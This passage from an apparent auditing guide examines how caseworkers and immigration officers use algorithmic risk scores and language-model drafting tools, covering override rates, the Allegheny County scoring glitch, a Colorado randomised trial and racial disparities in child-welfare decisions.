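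Some of the disagreement was about what call screeners should assess. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted events over the next two years. A better explanation of the model would not have settled this, because managers had to decide whether a distant risk justified investigating a family when the current allegation was minor, and then tell their staff.

New staff may read scores differently from experienced colleagues. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that the decisions of less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. This finding does not show which group decided better. But as senior workers retire, an agency loses the people who know how to screen a call without a score, so an auditor should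 interview both senior workers and recent recruits.

### When the tool has no usable answer

Saxena and Guha's fieldwork is the best source on what staff do when a tool cannot settle a case. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the study also uses 20 interviews. Much of the study concerns CANS, the assessment that caseworkers manipulated to protect foster parents' pay. The state also used CANS to recommend mental health services and to choose a level of foster care from 1 to 5, with the best-trained foster parents at the higher levels.

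Information is usually missing when a case begins. The agency first holds a 90-minute meeting within 45 days, where staff from several teams share what they know about the family and agree who will do what next. They meet again at about five, ten and fifteen months, and these later meetings tend to be more informative because people have learned more by then.

A meeting does not help when the form has no place for what staff know. One consultant described a child who had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season, when a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores before the crisis. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, found a similar gap in a Washington State risk assessment, whose scores differed significantly from the same caseworkers' written notes about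 the families' risks. An auditor should read the notes alongside the form, particularly where a score changes without an obvious event to explain it.

In Allegheny County, a supervisor who lacked the facts could return a report to the call screener, who might phone the original caller again, but the Douglas County teams had to decide with the information they had. An auditor should ask whether staff can wait for more information, and what happens to the child or claimant while they wait.

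When a CANS score conflicts with the case, staff first have to work out what the conflict means. A therapist told the researchers that children's behaviour often gets worse at the start of therapy, because they have begun confronting what happened to them. A worse score at that stage could mean treatment was working. Caseworkers were unaware of this concern, and one supervisor discussed it only after the researchers raised it. Two people at the same agency could therefore have read the same score in opposite ways.

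The second step depends on what the rules allow. Most interviewees said they had to use the foster care level that CANS recommended. If they thought it was wrong, in practice they could edit the answers until the recommendation changed. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without attracting attention.

Sometimes staff cannot follow a recommendation even though it is right. CANS might recommend a residential care centre for a child with severe needs when no centre has a place. Staff then change the scores to fit a group home or foster home that does have one, even if it is poorly equipped for that child. Afterwards, the official data show a child with moderate needs in a suitable home. Anyone who used those data to plan services would underestimate demand for residential care and might conclude that the state needed fewer places.

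Saxena and Guha call this "repair work" because staff are trying to make the tool serve the child. The term fairly describes their motives, but the repair also damages the data. The agency could avoid some of the damage by letting staff record the recommended placement, the actual placement and the reason for any difference. An investigator could compare CANS recommendations with vacancies on the same dates to see whether scores fell when places ran out.

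Only two of the 20 people interviewed for the study were case managers, who visit families and carry out assessments. The researchers chose experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years. As a result, the interviews reveal more about how supervisors and consultants understand these practices than about how a new employee copes with them.

### Checking what a language model wrote

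Checking a language model's summary or draft is different from deciding what to do about a risk score. The caseworker has to decide whether the text is true, and a fluent paragraph can leave out the most important fact without containing any obvious mistake.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language tools on casenotes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers agree a plan with each family, with goals such as a father learning to control his anger, and record progress in their notes. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 to look for notes relevant to these goals, and compared its results with their own labels. They could run the model on local computers to protect the data.

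They concluded that the tools could help flag progress or departures from the plan. But the tools failed to detect developments that called for a social worker's judgement, which is where staff would most want help. In a hypothetical case, software might easily find a note that a father had completed an anger course, but miss a series of small remarks suggesting that his children were still afraid of him. A caseworker who relied on the software to choose which notes to read might never see those remarks. The study tested an old model on existing records, so it doesn't show how caseworkers would use such a tool or what current models can do.

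Social workers in Britain already use language models on real cases. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others about AI in local government and special-needs education between June and August 2025. One participant described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and noticed, when she read the summary, that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person might not have received the right care plan.

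This story is second-hand, and the paper does not describe the mistake or how long the social worker took to find it. It is good evidence that checking can prevent harm, but it does not show how often checking works, because people can only tell stories about errors that someone noticed.

A larger British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, covered transcription tools that record conversations and turn them into notes. The researchers consulted 39 social workers, including senior staff involved in buying the tools, across 17 local authorities. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the magazine Professional Social Work, reports that one tool recorded suicidal thoughts for a client who had never mentioned any, though the social worker caught the error before it reached the case file. Another social worker knew of colleagues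 who had not proofread notes properly, leaving wrong names and a conversation about a cat on a child's file.

Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some social workers spent a few minutes checking drafts while others spent hours. Neither account of the study gives an average, and nobody yet seems to know how much checking is enough. A long check may mean that the draft was bad, that the case was complicated, or that the social worker was careful.

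Councils have more precise figures for the time they save. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a pilot with 20 staff saved about 11 hours a week. An auditor should ask whether a figure like this already subtracts the time spent checking the tool's output. Suppose a social worker records ten conversations a week. At ten minutes each, checking would take less than two hours, but at an hour each it would take ten hours, nearly the whole saving.

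Accuracy figures need similar care. Coram (2025) describes a social care pilot in which staff completed notes and assessments 50–60% faster and transcripts were more than 96% accurate. If that means 96% of the words, the transcript of a 5,000-word conversation could still contain nearly 200 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but one missing "not" could reverse what a client said about feeling safe at home. The summary could also be poor even if the transcript were perfect.

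The social workers in the Ada Lovelace study were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. Some could leave work on time, pay more attention to the person they were meeting, or record details they would otherwise have forgotten. Handwritten notes contain mistakes too, so a fair test would compare corrected AI notes with the notes the same overworked social workers used to write. But the benefits depend on how managers use the time saved. One manager wanted to see if social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. If the second visit takes up the time they need to check the notes, more errors will probably reach the files.

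Some errors are almost impossible to find by checking one case at a time. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when summarising case notes. A social worker who reads one woman's summary has no summary of a matching man's case to compare it with. The council or supplier would have to find this bias by running the same notes through the model twice, changing only the person's gender.

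Corrections are also hard to study afterwards. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* points out that a reviewer who fixes a mistake usually leaves no trace of it in the file. The finished note looks the same whether the social worker rewrote half of it or approved it unread. An agency could keep the original drafts for a small sample of cases, with suitable data protection, and compare them with the final versions. It could also ask staff to time their checks for a fortnight. Someone would still need to compare a few of the unchanged drafts with the recordings.

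Local authorities differ on when AI transcription is acceptable. CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care, notes in its commentary on the Ada Lovelace study that some authorities ban it for statutory assessments or safeguarding. Others allow it in statutory work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. Where it is allowed, the social worker's review is the main protection against a false record, so the authority should be able to explain what a review involves and when staff have time to do it.

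### Testing the training

Attendance records are weak evidence of what staff understand. All the Douglas County caseworkers took a three-hour course on their tool, and the county told them the score ignored the current report and did not require any particular decision. Even so, some admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used. In Allegheny County, staff remembered learning how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall learning what went into it. Participants in the British interviews said there was no formal AI training, and one described a jargon-filled policy that was "buried somewhere".

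One agency in the Wisconsin fieldwork made training part of casework. It developed its own tool, 7ei, which tracks seven aspects of a child's trauma and support, and staff score it together in special meetings. The agency teaches the detailed scoring rules to only one member of each team, who leads the discussion, so the others can concentrate on the child. New caseworkers learn by hearing experienced colleagues explain why something has gone wrong and what might help. Staff liked this approach and thought it led to better results in some cases, though the researchers did not measure this independently. The approach also took much more staff time and specialist support than a short online course would.

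An auditor can test training by asking three questions and checking the answers with the people who use the tool.

**Does the agency show staff known errors?** A trainer should be able to produce examples, such as a score based on the wrong relative or a summary containing invented suicidal thoughts. The auditor can then give staff a few old cases and see which errors they find and what they check. Some of the cases must be correct, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. The others must contain errors with a definite answer, such as a wrong name or an outdated address. A low risk score is not an error just because something bad happened later, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

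**Does the agency tell staff what data the score omits?** The simplest test is to ask several staff separately what data the tool uses, then compare their answers with the technical documentation. This would have exposed the mistake about criminal records in Douglas County and the one about welfare records in Allegheny. But more explanation is not always better. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed 12 Allegheny staff possible changes to the tool's screen. The staff welcomed ways to understand the score and add their own knowledge, but were uncomfortable with comparisons to similar past cases and with statistical measures of uncertainty. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong output. An agency should therefore check whether an explanation helps staff find errors, not only whether they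 like it.

**Does the agency tell staff when they may disagree?** Agencies nearly always write that staff may use their judgement. The auditor should give a new employee, an experienced one and a supervisor the same case, such as a parent in a custody dispute calling in a minor allegation that scores 19. Each should explain what they could do, whose permission they would need, and what would happen to them if they did it often. If the new employee believes there is a limit on overrides and the supervisor says there isn't, the training has failed, regardless of what is in the manual.

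## Measuring when staff override the tool

Staff may suspect that they override a tool too often, but an auditor needs a count. The override rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that officials do not follow:

override rate = recommendations staff rejected ÷ recommendations staff saw and were free to reject

An agency can greatly change its measured override rate even if its staff behave the same way, mostly by choosing which cases to count in the denominator.

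### Which cases to count

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, excluded three groups of referrals from its analysis. (A referral is one report to the hotline, which may concern several children.) The software showed no score for 7.5% of referrals. Another 19% fell under rules that require an investigation, for example because the caller alleged sexual abuse. Of the remaining referrals, 19% concerned families already under investigation, so the call worker had nothing to decide. That left 11,802 referrals. If the researchers had kept the compulsory investigations, each one with a high score would have looked like a call worker agreeing with the tool.

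They also had to choose whether to count referrals or records. The 11,802 referrals contained 27,575 records, one for each child. Call workers make one decision per referral, so counting records would give a family with four children four times the weight of a family with one.

A larger example is the Risk Classification Assessment, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to recommend whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. According to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases between July 2012 and December 2013, or 21.9%. But in 41,971 of the 228,095 cases, the tool made no recommendation and left the decision to an officer. Without those cases, the override rate is 26.8%.

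Measuring overrides also requires knowing whether staff saw the output. An official who reaches a different decision without opening the score has not overridden the tool. Agreement can also be misleading. Teams in Douglas County formed a view before they looked at the score, so a team that had already decided to investigate and then saw a score of 19 was not following the tool. A log that records the official's provisional decision and when they opened the score would separate these cases.

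Many logs hold much less. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) analysed ICE's tool using a spreadsheet obtained from the agency's records. It used the date of the assessment, the ratings for public safety and flight risk, the tool's initial recommendation, the final decision and the date of that decision. This is enough to calculate an override rate, but it would not show when an officer wanted to release someone and was overruled by a supervisor, because the final decision would match the tool's recommendation. A better log would record each staff member's decision separately, along with the version of the tool and the reason for any disagreement.

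Requiring officers to give a reason for an override does not guarantee a useful one. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a later inspector general's report, from June 2024. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released about 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general sampled 266 of these releases and, as HSToday reports, found insufficient justification in 190, so an auditor could not tell from most of the sampled records why officers had overridden the tool. The inspector general also found that ICE had not run the assessment at all for 33% of the people it detained, and an override rate cannot include them.

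Some disagreement never reaches the log, as when caseworkers changed a tool's inputs to protect foster placements.

### Why a rate cannot show good judgement

The override rate alone doesn't show whether staff are catching the tool's errors. If a tool gives the wrong recommendation in 5% of cases and staff override 5% of its recommendations, they may have caught every error, or they may have accepted every error and overridden only correct recommendations.

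A high override rate is no easier to interpret, since staff may know important facts the tool lacks or may dislike being told what to do. Managers who set a target for the rate will probably meet it without learning why staff disagreed.

ICE's figures include both very low and very high override rates. The inspector general's data make it possible to calculate a separate rate for each recommendation. "Bond" here means money a person pays to guarantee that they will return to court.

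| The tool's recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 119,674 | 2,383 | 2.0% |
| Detain, but allow release on bond | 64,892 | 46,959 | 72.4% |
| Release under supervision | 1,558 | 519 | 33.3% |
| All recommendations | 186,124 | 49,861 | 26.8% |

The overall rate of 26.8% describes none of these groups well. The direction of overrides matters as well as their frequency. About 87% of them made the outcome stricter, and in 42,957 cases officers denied a chance at bond that the tool would have allowed. One would expect this pattern from selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice mainly when it matches what one already believes.

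Other explanations are possible. The law requires ICE to detain some people, and the published table does not separate them from the rest. If many of the "detain" recommendations were for people officers could not release, the 2.0% partly measures a lack of discretion. The tool may also have recommended bond too often. An auditor would need the individual records, including the legal basis for each detention, to tell these explanations apart.

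Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used ICE records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They measured "dissent", the written objections of officers and supervisors, which is not quite the same as a changed decision. Under the version of the tool in use after the 2012 election, staff dissented from 32.6% of low ratings for security risk and 17.8% of high ones. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, both rates were lower, at 20.3% and 1.7%, but the gap between them was wider.

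They also found that dissent under the later version rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, though the scoring rules stayed the same. They attribute part of the rise to the political views of ICE staff. The size of that effect is uncertain because the mix of cases also changed over those months, and their statistical model adjusts only for measured differences. Still, a single annual override rate would not have shown the rise.

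Sometimes the override rate falls because the agency changes the tool. ICE told the DHS inspector general that it had cut overrides from 21.9% to 7.6% in the first eight months of 2014 by adjusting the scoring and decision rules. The inspector general objected that ICE was measuring whether the recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". A tool that always predicted the officer's decision would have an override rate of zero without contributing anything to the decision.

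ICE went further in 2017, when it stopped the tool from recommending release at all. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before, so tracking that rate would have revealed little of the change's effect on releases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which is another reason to log officers' and supervisors' decisions separately.

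The lowest rate reported for a whole tool comes from Poland, though the figure is second-hand. GISWatch describes a system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. If these accounts are right, the low rate reflects the clerks' working conditions more than the tool's accuracy. The figure deserves less weight than ICE's, because anyone can recalculate ICE's from the published table.

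### The Allegheny glitch

The software fault in Allegheny County let researchers identify wrong scores, which no agency could decently show to call workers as an experiment.

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier referrals might have appeared to have none. The fault usually made the score too low but sometimes made it too high. Call workers did not know about it, and the county did not fix it until February 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained scores recalculated from corrected inputs and compared them with the scores call workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

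The researchers first checked that staff were using the tool at all. Call workers investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, probably because the county lacked the resources for more, but they chose different referrals. Among those whose recalculated scores were high enough for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff who ignored the tool would not have changed their decisions in this way.

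Staff did not follow the tool blindly either. They investigated 66% of all referrals with a mandatory flag, an override rate of 34%. When the fault alone had caused the flag, they investigated 57%, an override rate of 43%.

The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two figures would have been about the same. Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, and outside the highest range they treated these referrals much like those with correct scores.

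### What 1,000 flags would look like

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of cases. Suppose the tool puts a mandatory flag on 1,000 referrals, and 200 of those flags (20%) are false. The 20% rate is hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic clear.

Staff investigate 66% of the 1,000 referrals, so they override 340 flags. They investigate 57% of the 200 false flags, or 114, and override the other 86. The remaining 254 overrides come from the 800 flags the tool calculated correctly.

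| | Investigated | Overridden | Total | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 114 | 86 | 200 | 43% |
| Correctly calculated flags | 546 | 254 | 800 | about 32% |
| All flags | 660 | 340 | 1,000 | 34% |

Staff in this example are only somewhat selective. They override false flags more often than correct ones, but more than half the false flags still lead to an investigation, and about three-quarters of the overrides reject a correct flag. Neither fact can be worked out from the 34% alone.

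The 254 overrides are not necessarily mistakes. A family's history may justify a score of 19 even though the new allegation is trivial, or another agency may already be helping. Some of the 86 overrides of false flags may also have been wrong, since a family can be dangerous because of factors that the tool does not include. Judging either group of overrides would require evidence about what happened to the children afterwards.

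False flags seem to have been much rarer than 20%. In 2022 the same researchers published a stricter analysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, of 10,946 referrals made after the tool was introduced. Of the 932 mandatory flags, 41 (4.4%) were false. At that rate, 1,000 flags would include 44 false ones. Staff would override about 19 of those and about 321 of the correctly calculated flags, so only about one override in 18 would remove a false flag.

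Such a small number also makes the 57% figure imprecise. If it came from roughly 41 referrals, its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. 66% is well within that range, so the apparent skill at rejecting false flags could be due to chance.

The 2022 analysis also found slight evidence in the other direction. Staff investigated wrongly flagged referrals more often than the analysis would predict for similar referrals without a flag. The researchers describe this as a hint of automation bias, although the difference did not meet their threshold for statistical significance. It is compatible with the earlier result, because a false flag may make staff more likely to investigate but have less effect than a flag that the family's history supports.

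The evidence about missing flags is much stronger, because there were 1,958 of them. More than two-thirds of the referrals that should have carried a mandatory flag lacked one, yet staff investigated these about as often as the flagged referrals. Most of the unflagged referrals still had fairly high scores, so staff had some warning from the tool, but call workers did not need the flag itself to recognise a worrying referral.

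The two analyses also show how much the counting rules matter. Staff investigated 77% of the referrals that warranted a flag in the later analysis, compared with 71% in the earlier one. Both covered the same county, tool and period, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers selected and counted referrals. An agency that wants to track its override rate over time should write down its counting rules and use the same ones each year.

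### How far the glitch study goes

The recalculated score corrects the tool's output, but it could still misstate a child's risk, because the tool could be wrong about a family even with perfect data. Some scores also changed because the case information changed after the first call. For example, staff might have later identified a different person as the alleged abuser. The recalculated score would then use information that the call worker did not have, and the original score would count as an error even though nobody could have noticed it at the time.

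The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from a family's other characteristics, so errors were not spread randomly across families the way they would have been in an experiment. Families with long records had more information for a faulty query to turn into zero, and may also have been the subject of more serious calls. A call worker who investigated such a family could have been responding to the allegation without suspecting that the score was wrong.

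*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of the same hotline, reports that at the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. The difference fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and other details of the referral. More than half of the apparent correction therefore reflects measured differences between the referrals. The rest may reflect what staff found in the databases or heard on the phone.

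The fault affected the information that went into the score, but call workers could also open the county's database and read the correct records of a family's earlier referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this probably helped a great deal. Their result therefore offers no reassurance about offices where officials see only a score or have two minutes for each case. It is better evidence for giving staff the underlying records than for relying on a person to catch any tool's mistakes.

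Many of the call workers had also learned to screen referrals before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired later would do as well.

### Senior and junior call screeners

The heterogeneity study offers a partial answer. It covered 76 call screeners and 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, again excluding those where staff had no discretion. Eleven senior screeners each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners started after its introduction and handled at least 300 each. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff, who handled about a quarter of the referrals.

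Junior screeners followed the score modestly more closely than senior screeners did. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score made a senior screener about 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate, compared with 1.1 points for a junior one. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the likelihood of investigation therefore rose by about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors also investigated more referrals overall. At a score of 13, about the average, a senior screener was roughly six percentage points more likely to investigate than a junior one.

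If juniors depended too heavily on the score, they should have coped worse with the glitch, but the study found no clear sign that they did. Both groups were evidently using information besides the score. Among referrals without a mandatory flag, seniors were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when a score of the same value was correct, and juniors were about 15 points more likely.

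This result is encouraging, but the juniors worked alongside people who remembered the job without the tool, and experienced supervisors could send their referrals back. It does not show what would happen once all of those people had left. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to senior screeners, which could explain part of the difference in how often the two groups investigated.

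An agency can run a similar test without waiting for a software fault. It can take a sample of old cases, correct any errors in the input data as they stood on the day of the decision, and run the tool again. It can then compare the override rate for recommendations that change with the rate for those that stay the same. The sample has to be large because errors may be rare. To estimate an override rate of around 43% to within five percentage points, the agency would need about 380 recommendations known to be wrong. If only 4.4% of recommendations were wrong, as with Allegheny's mandatory flags, it would have to recheck more than 8,500 to find that many.

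## Judging whether overrides improve decisions

Even a complete count of overrides would not show whether anyone was better off because of them. To find out, an auditor has to compare three ways of deciding the same kind of case: staff without the tool, the tool without staff, and staff with the tool. Leaving one out can mislead the auditor, because staff with the tool may do better than the tool alone but no better than they did before the agency bought it, or better than before but worse than if they had followed every recommendation.

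The auditor also needs an outcome other than the one the tool predicts. Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home. If a call worker sends help early enough to keep a family together, an auditor who looks only at removals will count the investigation as a false alarm. Removals also depend on the decision under study, because an agency is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never visits. Courts have a similar problem, since nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have missed a hearing.

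Hospital records avoid much of this difficulty because neither the caseworkers nor the tool's developers produce them, and they cover both children whose cases the agency closed and those it investigated.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that staff can make good use of a risk score. It describes a randomised trial, using hospital records, at a child-protection agency in a large Colorado county. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Staff could see the scores for roughly half the families, while the scores for the rest, the control group, stayed hidden. Families remained in the same group if they were reported again.

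Teams of about five caseworkers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For each report, they read out the allegation, looked up the family's history and took notes, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, checked for a score. The tool had the same designers as Douglas County's and also scored the risk of removal from 1 to 20 without using the new allegation. The score came with no recommendation, and staff faced no penalty for ignoring it. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and may have looked at it in more.

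The researchers built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs, and emergencies that ordinary care might have prevented. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children.

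The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, but chose different ones. Children whose cases they closed after seeing a score later suffered less harm than those whose cases they closed without one, so the teams had apparently become better at recognising who did not need a visit. When teams with the score investigated, caseworkers found injuries on about 11% of the children, compared with 6% in the control group.

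Surprisingly, the teams investigated nearly the same share of children at every score, and access to the tool barely changed this. An auditor who looked only for a link between scores and decisions would have concluded that staff ignored the tool. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of adding up a family's history, so they could consider what had changed. The meeting notes offer modest support for this. Teams who could see a score mentioned siblings or custody about 7% more often, and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", about 6.5% more often. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

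### How much weight the trial can bear

The 21% figure is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068 and a margin of error that runs from a fall of more than 40% to a very slight rise. The researchers registered the six kinds of visit before analysing the results, but not the index that combines them. They found no significant change in removals or repeat reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals reliably.

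The results on inequality are weaker still. In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children, and girls more than boys. Access to the score reduced these differences by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result because of an error involving a command in the statistical software, which the February 2026 version corrects.

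One racial difference clearly shrank. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the score, the two groups were investigated at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the exact size of the change is unreliable.

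Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the centre also supplied the trial's scores and the record of which families were in which group. The trial is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. These ties are a reason to want an independent team to repeat the trial, preferably somewhere less white, since 92% of the county's residents are white. They are not grounds for dismissing the result, because the hospital data came from an outside body and the researchers had published their plan.

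### Estimating what the tool would have done alone

State law prevented anyone from testing the Colorado tool without staff. The agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even when the family has no history and a very low score. It must not investigate a high-scoring family if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened under a simple rule. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. When the rule and the staff agreed about a child, the researchers could use what actually happened, but for the other children they had to make an assumption.

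| Staff without the score | The rule | Outcome the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | What happened to the child |
| Closed the case | Close the case | What happened to the child |
| Investigated | Close the case | What happened to the child, assuming that closing the case would have done no harm |
| Closed the case | Investigate | What happened to the child, minus an assumed benefit from an investigation |

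Suppose a child in the last row was 0.8 standard deviations above average on the harm index. If an investigation reduces harm by 0.5 standard deviations, the researchers would count that child as 0.3 above average. They repeated the calculation for a range of benefits because nobody knows the true benefit, and they never let a child's harm fall below the level for no hospital visits.

In the third row, the rule can cancel investigations without hurting anyone, which favors the rule. Even so, staff with the score did slightly better than the rule for any benefit below one standard deviation, which is already about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children. The gap was well within the margin of error, so the estimate is good evidence that the county had little to gain from replacing its teams with the rule, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the teams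 "would outperform" it.

A second estimate addresses overrides more directly. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whose cases staff closed, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score and about 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw the score and closed the case anyway seem mostly to have had good reason, and forcing them to investigate would have prevented little extra harm. The difference in harm is only borderline significant (p = 0.07) because few children have a score of 20.

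The rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than staff carried out without any tool. The researchers found no sign that the extra investigations would have protected those children better than the teams' decisions did.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for Allegheny County. The first version of the county's tool gave no recommendation for most reports, so the researchers created one by supposing that the county had investigated every child in a report with a score of 15 or more between August 2016 and May 2018. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% of Black children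 and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

Those well-known figures are out of date. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that the identity numbers in their data contained errors and it had a better way to exclude families with an active case. The corrections cut the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697. The new results are in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

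| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff still had a much smaller gap than the hypothetical rule, so the main finding held. Part of the difference comes from setting the rule's cutoff at a score of 15. Under that rule, the county would have investigated about 59% of these Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. A stricter rule would have a smaller gap, but probably not as small as the staff's. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory flag, it would have investigated 27% of the whole group, with a gap of 11.7 points.

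The corrections reversed another finding. The original paper reported that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected results, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, but Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it measures accuracy against the events the tool predicts, while staff were trying to judge something else.

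The researchers showed staff the results and asked how they had reduced the gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, reports that the staff were not surprised. They thought the tool scored families too high for having a lot of contact with public services, which is more common among Black families in the county. A few deliberately tried to correct for this. Most said the smaller gap was a side effect of reading old records for what they showed about the current allegation, instead of counting each one against the parents.

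A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a difference could be justified if children in one group were in more danger. They had no hospital records or other independent measure of harm, so the study shows that staff changed the pattern produced by the tool's scores, but not whether children were safer as a result.

### Why the county can also credit the tool

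The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* seems to contradict this finding. It reports that the tool reduced racial disparities, cutting the Black–white gap in removals among investigated reports by 73%, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Investigators never see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

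A journal article on the same question reports a smaller effect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports about Black and white children before and after the tool arrived, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap in investigation rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and fell by 3.3 points afterwards. For removals, they also used a control group of allegations that staff must investigate by law, which the tool cannot affect. The removal gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, a result significant only at the 10% level. They counted removals among all the reports they studied, whether or not staff investigated them, so the 48% is not directly comparable with the county's 73%, but anyone who quotes the 73% should also mention the 48%.

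The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff before they had it. Suppose staff without the tool would investigate 50 out of 100 Black families and 42 out of 100 white families, a gap of 8. The tool alone would select 68 and 50, a gap of 18. Staff using the tool find four white families with worrying histories that they would have missed, but discount the high scores of Black families whose records are old. They end up investigating 50 Black families and 46 white families, a gap of 4, which is smaller than the gap for staff alone or the tool alone.

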